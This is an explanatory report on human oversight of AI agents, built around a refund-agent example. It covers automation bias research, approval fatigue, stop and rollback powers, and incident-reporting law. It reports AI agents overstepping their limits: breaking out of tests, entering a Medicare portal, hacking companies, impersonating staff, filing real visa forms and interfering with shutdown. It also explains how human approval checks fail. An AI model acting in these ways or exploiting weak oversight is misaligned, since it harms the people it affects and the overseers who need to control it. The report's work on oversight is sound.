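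Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on that output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

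Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's clause on automation bias concentrates on developers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and is hard to enforce. For example, a developer can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the operator decides how many cases a clerk must get through in an hour.

Singapore's voluntary framework gives more practical detail. IMDA advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and to let users add their own limits. Approval requests should be short but state the risk, and for high-risk actions the reviewer may have to give a written reason before deciding. If no reviewer is reachable, the system should refuse the action.

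IMDA also tells companies to audit their human oversight regularly. They can track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, how long people take to respond, and which reviewers decide very differently from the rest. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and short response times may mean fatigue or automation bias.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough information to use an override well. If the headphone refund had appeared on the clerk's screen, the screen would have drawn on the same order database as the agent and shown no earlier refund, so even the most careful clerk would have approved it. Approval prompts for coding agents often give too little information as well. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line. A command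 that runs a script can look routine whatever the script does. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, adds a plain-language explanation of complex commands and their side effects.

A reviewer's competence and time also matter. Someone who can't program cannot judge whether a program is sound, and a clerk who reviews 10,000 refunds in a 160-hour month has about 58 seconds for each, even without breaks.

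The reviewer also needs the authority to enforce a rejection, and must not be penalized for using it. If the shop pays clerks by the number of refunds they process, every refund they stop to investigate costs them money. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither Article 26 nor Article 14 sets a minimum time per decision or forbids employers from penalising staff for overrides.

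### Reviewing refunds as a detection problem

Suppose a clerk reviews every refund before the agent pays it. For simplicity, suppose all 10,000 of the agent's monthly decisions are refunds and 100 of them are wrong. The clerk's hit rate, *h*, is the share of wrong refunds the clerk stops, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct refunds the clerk stops.

With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the clerk stops 80 wrong refunds and 990 correct ones. Only about 7% of the stops are justified. If *b* is the share of refunds that are wrong, the justified share of stops is:

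*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Because *b* is only 1%, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. For half the stops to be justified at the same hit rate, the clerk would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8%.

If each stop meant a final refusal, the review would lower the accuracy of the shop's decisions from 99% with the agent alone to 89.9%, because 990 customers would lose refunds they deserved. A stop should therefore lead to a second check.

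Suppose the second check takes five minutes, is always correct, and costs the shop 40 cents a minute in wages. The 80 prevented payments save $6,400, and the 1,070 second checks cost $2,140. The $4,260 difference pays for about 64 seconds of initial review per refund, barely more time than the clerk has.

If tiredness cuts the hit rate to 40%, 60 wrong refunds pass instead of 20, and the savings fall to $3,200. After the shop pays for the second checks, the remaining savings cover only 17 seconds of review per refund, so the shop would lose money on the review.

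This would hardly show up in the number of overrides, which falls by only 4%, from 1,070 to 1,030, while the number of missed errors triples. A low override rate is also ambiguous. A perfect clerk would stop 100 refunds a month, or 1%. A clerk who stopped 100 at random would have the same rate but catch only about one wrong refund.

The shop needs to know both *h* and *f*. It can estimate false alarms from the second checks, but missed errors are harder to find. The alert clerk approves 8,930 refunds, of which 20 are wrong, so a random sample of 500 approved refunds would include only about one of the wrong ones.

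### Experiments on automation bias

Governments required human oversight before there was good evidence that it worked. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies call for.

Two years later, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also did better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, whereas a clerk who reviews an agent that is right 99% of the time is less accurate than the agent.

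Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' share from 82.3% to 45.5%.

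The effect looks smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the errors larger. Giving their own estimate first may have protected the experts. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

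How much people defer also depends on who they are and what they have at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine relied on online crowd workers, who had little reason to check carefully. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found weaker evidence or none. Expertise and realistic tasks can't be relied on to prevent the bias, however, since the participants in the mammography study were radiologists reading mammograms.

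The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors if a correction took extra effort. The shop's clerks would probably also correct fewer errors if they could approve with one click but had to fill in a form to reject.

Explaining an AI's recommendations does not always keep them from misleading people. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system explained its recommendations visually. It also cites a 2026 trial in which doctors with AI help diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

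### People supervising agents

Supervising an agent is harder than judging a single suggestion, because the agent hands over finished work that may look right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

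Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results and failed to fix the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor way to find missed errors.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This gives some support to IMDA's advice to track response times, but part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. Clerks who know that the shop is timing them can also wait before clicking.

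Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment with a worse result. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The experimenters replaced one of the prompts with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

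An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, used these results to justify making this automatic check the default. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, who were not risking projects of their own. Even so, the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the same pattern as a hypothesis.

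People catch more threats when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players caught 66% of threats on average. About a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew that their task was to spot them. Anthropic's testers instead faced one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

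The game also shows why hit rates should be reported with false-alarm rates. Thirty-five percent of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the other players who caught every threat did so by blocking every command.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that similar caution helped people on web pages designed to manipulate them, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page, which created new blind spots.

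### How often users approve and interrupt

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because users who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the commands were harmless.

By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that a sizable minority of its internal users allow every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

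*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups. Nobody knows how many other users approved everything without harm, so these counts don't show how risky that is.

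Users who stop approving each step may still be watching the agent. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work afterwards in 45.7%, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Developers in these sessions therefore exercised most of their control after the agent had acted. That is tolerable for unreleased code but much less so for payments. Language models classified the objections, and the developers had volunteered to share their sessions, so other users may behave differently.

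Some finished work gets no visible human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 code changes made by AI agents and accepted by established projects in May and June 2026. On GitHub, which hosts the projects, 44.3% of the changes had no human reviewer, although someone may have read the code before submitting it.

### Blame without control

Critics see misplaced blame as a worse problem than missed errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Green argued that when governments require an official to check an algorithm, the rule makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency that chose it to the official who uses it.

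Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the criticism to agents. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to check the output for mistakes, but users have almost no means to do this effectively. Long use of automation also weakens the skills reviewers need. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and operators to design agents and organise work in ways that support reviewers' judgement, and to treat this as no less important than the agent's capabilities.

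The shop could easily create a crumple zone. If a clerk had approved the headphone refund, the log would show the clerk's name, although the error came from a database that the clerk couldn't correct. Even the alert clerk, who catches 80% of wrong refunds, lets 240 through in a year, and any one of these, viewed alone, could look like carelessness. A fair inquiry would also question whoever set the clerk's workload and decided what the screen shows.

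### Fewer checkpoints, planted errors and institutional review

One reply to the critics is to ask people for fewer decisions and choose them better. Suppose a simple rule picks out 1,000 suspicious refunds that include 60 of the 100 wrong ones, and the agent pays the rest without review. With the alert clerk's original rates, the results compare as follows:

| Review | Refunds reviewed | Wrong refunds stopped | Correct refunds stopped | Wrong refunds paid |
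|---|---|---|---|---|
| All refunds, alert clerk | 10,000 | 80 | 990 | 20 |
| All refunds, tired clerk | 10,000 | 40 | 990 | 60 |
| Selected refunds, alert clerk | 1,000 | 48 | 94 | 52 |

Selective review does worse than full review by an alert clerk but slightly better than full review by a tired one, and it takes a tenth of the work. About a third of the stops are now justified, so the clerk has more reason to take each case seriously. But the result depends on which cases the rule stops, and the shop's current $100 limit would let the $80 errors through.

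Some evidence suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap may only mean that plans need changes more often, and it doesn't show that users catch dangerous plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends confirming the goal before the agent starts, letting low-risk actions proceed, and making mistakes reversible so that reviewers don't have to catch every one in advance. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

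The shop can also plant known errors among the real cases to measure a clerk's hit rate directly. If the clerk catches 16 of 20 planted refunds, the estimated hit rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. The planted refunds have to resemble real mistakes, and the shop has to avoid paying them out.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, it fades quickly, so an annual exercise would do little to keep reviewers alert.

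Green proposed moving the main burden from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say. Brunel University's *Report on Informed AI Adoption in Government*, based on a review of more than 40 studies, similarly recommends independent oversight and human reviewers who correct a system's output rather than merely validate it.

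In the shop, the finance director's questions about the order database would be institutional review. Repairing the database would prevent every future error like the headphone one, which no clerk could have caught on screen. There is little evidence for institutional review either. Jorgensen and colleagues found that most practitioners they interviewed could not name any best-practice guidelines for AI governance, and they state that their collection cannot show whether oversight works. A later inquiry also comes too late for a customer waiting for a refund today, so the shop still needs a clerk with the power to approve or reject it.

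## Stopping a system and undoing its actions

A clerk who rejects refunds one at a time can't keep up with an agent that goes wrong over and over. The usual answer is a "kill switch", but one switch rarely does everything the shop needs. An agent that can no longer pay refunds may still hold working passwords, other copies of it may still be running, and the money it has paid out is still gone. The shop therefore needs four separate powers:

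| Power | What it ends | What remains | Possible holder in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the next action | New payments | The running agent, its credentials, past payments | Any clerk on duty |
| Revoking credentials | Access to systems that accept them | Running copies, past payments | IT administrator |
| Shutting down all copies | Everything the agent does | Half-finished tasks, past payments | Head of customer service |
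| Reversing past actions | Some of the damage | Whatever nobody can undo | Finance director |

### Refusing, revoking and shutting down

A clerk can refuse the agent's next action by setting the switch that the permission software checks before each payment. This check has to be very fast because it slows every request a little, and Oswal and Cadeddu add that operators hesitate to use a slow switch. The agent keeps running and may still tell customers that their money is on its way, so somebody has to take over those conversations. The shop can safely let many people use the switch because a clerk can lift the block a minute later with little lost.

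The switch has no effect on systems that never check it. If the agent also has a key to the payment account, an administrator has to cancel the key and end any open sessions, since some systems check a credential only at login. This is much quicker with a list of access routes prepared in advance. AWS advises companies to catalogue API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and the trust links between services.

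Revoking an agent's access can also leave a task half finished. Suppose the agent marks an order as refunded and then loses access to the payment system before sending the money. The customer gets nothing, but the shop's records show a completed refund. The shop can avoid this by having its software mark the order as "pending" first and "refunded" only after the payment processor confirms the payment.

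To shut down the agent, the operator first disables whatever launches it, because many hosting platforms automatically replace a program that stops. The operator then saves the logs and each copy's working memory, ends all fifty copies, and checks that none are still running. Stopping sub-agents that run at other companies requires separate requests to those companies. Clerks take over the unfinished tasks and need to know the last step that took effect in each, or they may pay a customer twice.

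The developer can also withdraw the model from all its customers, including those whose agents work well. But nobody can recall model weights once the developer has published them. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to pay particular attention to channels through which someone could copy a model's weights or run the model unmonitored.

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation. A fault in the agent's own program can also disable any controls inside it, which is why Oswal and Cadeddu keep controls outside that program.

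### Reversing what the agent did

Engineers undo actions in two ways. A rollback restores data to an earlier state, for example from a backup. Compensation is a new action that offsets the old one. A shop can roll back its order database, though it would lose any orders that arrived after the backup. It can't reverse a mistaken payment in a customer's bank account this way, so it has to ask the customer to return the money.

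Clerks start with the log, which should list every action since the fault began. They separate the wrong refunds from the right ones, cancel the wrong ones that are still pending, and compensate for those that have gone through. They should usually work backwards from the latest action, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. They then compare the result with the bank statements. The finance director could sensibly authorise this work, since chasing a customer for $80 may cost the shop more than $80.

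Physical actions are harder to undo. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate control layer for robots in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. When conditions changed during a task, robots without the layer always continued unsafely, while robots with it did so 22.2% of the time. Recovery attempts succeeded 90.7% of the time. Methods that only screened actions in advance detected none of the problems that arose later, while the new layer detected 61.3%. These results are encouraging for a simulation, but a real robot can't undo some kinds of damage, such as a broken glass.

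### How much harm happens before the stop

The damage depends on how fast the agent does harm and how long people take to stop it:

harm before the stop = rate of harmful actions × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect) × harm per action

Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent pay five wrong refunds a minute, at $80 each. Staff need 30 minutes to notice and another 10 to find a manager who agrees to stop the agent. The agent's last credential takes 5 more minutes to expire. In those 45 minutes, the agent pays 225 wrong refunds totaling $18,000, more than twice what its ordinary errors cost in a month.

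Every minute of delay costs $400. Detection accounts for $12,000 of the loss, the decision for $4,000, and the wait for the credential for $2,000. An instant switch would therefore save only $2,000, whereas an alert that halved the detection time would save $6,000. The decision may be the cheapest delay to shorten, because that would only require changing a rule. If any clerk could set the switch without asking, the decision might take one minute instead of ten, saving $3,600.

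Detection looks like the weak point at AI laboratories too. After agents broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, the laboratories quickly tightened containment. But according to *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), the laboratories' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do.

The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* is about outside attackers, who by one firm's figures took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move beyond the first system they entered. It advises organisations to decide in advance which protections act automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service. AWS similarly suggests a decision tree that covers what a company can isolate without breaking its live systems, and the consequences of doing nothing.

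The formula assumes a steady rate. If fraudsters had found the fault and were telling their friends, the rate might double every 15 minutes. The same 45 minutes would then cost about $60,600, including about $14,300 for the last five, so an instant switch would be worth seven times as much as before.

### Failing closed or failing open

The permission software can break down. A system fails closed if agents are blocked from acting while that software is unreachable, and fails open if they carry on unchecked. Oswal and Cadeddu chose to fail closed because a system that fails open loses its guarantees when something goes wrong. They accept that an outage in the permission software then stops every agent that relies on it, so the software has to be as dependable as the most critical of those agents.

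For the shop, a one-hour outage would delay about 14 refund decisions. If each delay costs $1 in complaints and staff time, failing closed costs $14. Failing open costs nothing extra if the agent behaves normally, but if the faulty update were active during that hour and nobody stopped the agent some other way, the agent would pay 300 wrong refunds, worth $24,000. Failing closed is cheaper if the chance of this is above roughly 1 in 1,700. An attacker may cause the outage to get past the checks, which makes the chance higher than if outages and faults coincided only by accident.

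The argument is weaker where inaction does harm. A hospital agent that sends urgent test results to doctors shouldn't stop because a permission server is down, and a drone that switches off in flight will crash. This is presumably why Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to a halt in a safe state. An operator can also decide separately for each type of action whether it should continue during an outage. The shop's agent, for example, could keep looking up orders but hold refunds in a queue.

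Failing closed also works only if the software detects the outage. Oswal and Cadeddu found a readiness check in their own system that, because of how they had built it, could never report that the system wasn't ready.

### Limits that work before anyone notices

A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. If the shop held every refund for an hour before sending the money, all 225 wrong refunds would still be in the queue when the agent stopped, and clerks could cancel them. Honest customers would wait an hour longer. Staff would also have to spot the problem in the queue, because the bank balance would still look normal.

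A spending limit reduces the loss without any waiting. The agent normally handles about 14 refunds an hour, which come to about $1,100 if they average $80, so a limit of $3,000 in any 60 minutes leaves room for busy periods. The faulty agent would reach it in about seven minutes, and the shop would lose less than $3,000 instead of $18,000. The limit has to cover all fifty copies together. Reaching it should block payments until a person allows them again, because otherwise the agent could lose another $3,000 every hour.

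Fraudsters could deliberately use up such a limit and leave honest customers without refunds, and a rush of returns after Christmas might trigger it even if the system was working correctly. The limit would also not prevent the 100 ordinary errors a month, which are too spread out to reach it.

Staged permissions limit the damage an agent can do while the shop learns how reliable it is. At first the agent might only look up orders, then propose refunds for a clerk to pay, then pay refunds of up to $20 itself, and finally up to $100. The shop should test the agent before each promotion. If the agent had to propose 300 correct refunds in a row before it could pay any itself, an agent with the shop's current 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing. After a stop, the agent could restart at a lower stage and regain its permissions by passing the tests again.

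### The US guidance and legal duties

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend doing most of the work before an incident. They advise organisations to write a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, build infrastructure that enforces it automatically, and have mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. They also recommend that people and AI systems try to defeat these controls before the organisation relies on them, and that staff practise detection, response and recovery in drills. The sixth practice covers shutting down undesired activity, and the seventh is to verify and strengthen containment before any agent resumes work.

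According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This makes sense for restarts, which can usually wait. It could delay a pause, so the automatic responses and the staff on duty should be able to act first. The NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use AI, not only those that train or test it, to adopt the guidance.

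The EU AI Act gives several parties a duty or power to stop a system. Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 26 requires operators to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither duty applies yet. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. None of these articles sets a time limit for completing these actions.

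California nearly adopted a more specific duty. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down all training and all copies under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. SB 53, which became law a year later, contains no such requirement.

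### Automatic stops in financial markets

Stock markets had fast software and automatic stops before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server kept sending orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

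Knight's first attempt at a fix made the losses worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there as well. A rollback is safe only if the earlier version is safe, and Knight would have done better to stop sending orders before looking for the cause. Little of the damage was reversible. Of the roughly 150 affected stocks, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six whose prices had moved furthest.

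A US rule already required brokers to have pre-trade controls, which block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a set credit or capital limit. The SEC concluded that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined the firm $12 million. EU rules for algorithmic trading now require limits on the price, value and volume of orders. They also limit how many times a strategy can repeat before the system switches off, and a designated employee must turn it back on. Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, but this kill function can't undo completed trades.

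Trading halts, which stop a whole market, have a more mixed record. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in a major futures contract was enough for prices to stabilise and begin to recover. In January 2016, China began pausing trading for 15 minutes when share prices fell 5% and ending it for the day when they fell 7%. Share prices hit both limits on 4 and 7 January, each time reaching the second within minutes of the pause ending. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the rule after four days.

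The pre-trade controls are the better model for the refund agent because they act on each payment and don't depend on anyone noticing a pattern. They work in finance because every order has to pass through a broker and an exchange. An AI agent may be able to act through many different systems, but most of the shop's refunds pass through one payment processor, which could enforce the $3,000 limit even if the shop's own software failed.

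## Incident reporting

Switching off the refund agent protects only one shop. Other shops running the same agent won't learn from that shop's losses unless somebody reports them. A report can cover a near miss or an incident, in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a government body. Information sharing, by contrast, is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.

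### From discovery to shared lessons

An incident has to get through six stages before it helps anyone else:

1. Somebody discovers that something went wrong.
2. The company decides that the event meets a threshold for reporting.
3. The company notifies the right people, and they read the notice.
4. Investigators find the cause.
5. The developer or operator repairs it.
6. Others who run similar systems learn about the cause and the repair.

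Some incidents are lost at every stage of reporting. A shop clerk who finds that an AI system has issued three double refunds may tell a manager, who may think $240 is too little to report to the developer. If the manager does report them, the developer may blame the shop's database and close the case. If there are six stages and each passes on 80% of incidents, only 26% reach the end. Making one stage perfect would raise that to 33%.

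A breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 got stuck at several of these stages. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal agent to research public spending on medicines. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

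| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of an inbox for public tip-offs | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 4 |

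The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so a 72-hour rule would have cut the 29 days after discovery to three but would not have shortened the 54 days before it. Better monitoring could have saved more time, as it could have when a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

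OpenAI said it had waited so that it could give the agencies a full account, and later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But early findings can be wrong. The September email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, whereas OpenAI's later public account listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A short first notice followed by corrections would inform agencies sooner and fix early errors.

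OpenAI also decided that its agents' activity at another Australian agency fell below its disclosure thresholds, because the access seemed consistent with what the public could see. OpenAI has not published those thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell what else fell below them.

### Mandatory, confidential and public reports

Mandatory reports go to an authority that can penalise a company for failing to report. They cover only the events the law defines, and companies have a reason to read the definition narrowly.

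Confidential voluntary reports can cover much smaller mistakes. US pilots, for example, can report their own errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. A pilot who does so within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the error was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. Such a system is good at finding hazards, but it can't measure how common they are, because nobody knows what share of pilots report.

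Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on the news. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707. Its pages describe the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as collecting incidents automatically from news sources. Anyone can search these databases, but they miss events that no journalist heard about. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that they also lack the prompts, logs and system details that investigators need to find a cause. Entries may increase only because newspapers have become more interested in AI.

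Some companies report their own incidents voluntarily. In October 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they attempted a database attack and impersonated Epoch's staff. Both organisations published accounts. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, says they did so because each was certain the other would. A company doesn't face that pressure if the victim never notices its agent.

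### Thresholds and deadlines

According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), no general US federal law requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, although older laws cover some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed. Neither rule may apply if an agent breaks into a company without exposing personal data or affecting investors.

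The rules written for AI differ most in what they count as an incident:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Key words of the threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident", which leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" |
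| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | The same definition | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models, to the state's emergency office | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
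| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or test agents, to affected parties, government and the public | "Significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls; also near misses | Voluntary |

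Article 73 will have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems start to apply. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay" under Article 55. Companies that sign it promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

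California's definition includes one kind of event that requires no injury. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. But a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no known case of an agent breaking out has clearly met California's threshold.

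The state laws also leave out the shop and most companies that build agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for using the money and computing power spent on training to decide which models it covers. They would base coverage on how independently an agent acts, where it runs and which tools it has. They also want reports from everyone in the supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't see what other people's copies do.

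Federal rules may become stricter. Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

### Three events of 2026 under these definitions

| Event | EU "serious incident" | State "critical safety incident" | US "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Probably not | No | Probably |
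| Gemini's intrusions | Unclear | Not clearly | Probably |
| Visa applications | Probably not | No | Probably, if the actions were "significant" |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Australian officials found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Nobody was hurt, and no essential service stopped. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. Experts disagree about whether the access was a hack, because the portal let guests send some queries without logging in. Their disagreement matters less under the US definition, which depends on the limits OpenAI had set for its agent, not on how well Australia protected its website. OpenAI says it had not authorised what the agent did.

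In the second case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If the testers had told the model to attack only practice targets, its attacks on real companies were uninstructed. The legal duty to report them is less clear. The state laws require the developer to report, but the laboratory ran the test, and a developer can't report what its testers don't tell it. In its November summary of a workshop on incident management, NIST lists how to divide responsibilities among developers, operators and users as future work.

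The visa applications did the least damage. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, but the department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode to the government. Hoefer considers it a good match for the US definition because the model crossed from a practice environment into a live one. Whether 20 unusable forms are "significant" is debatable, and the NIST, NSA and CISA guidance leaves a severity scale to future work.

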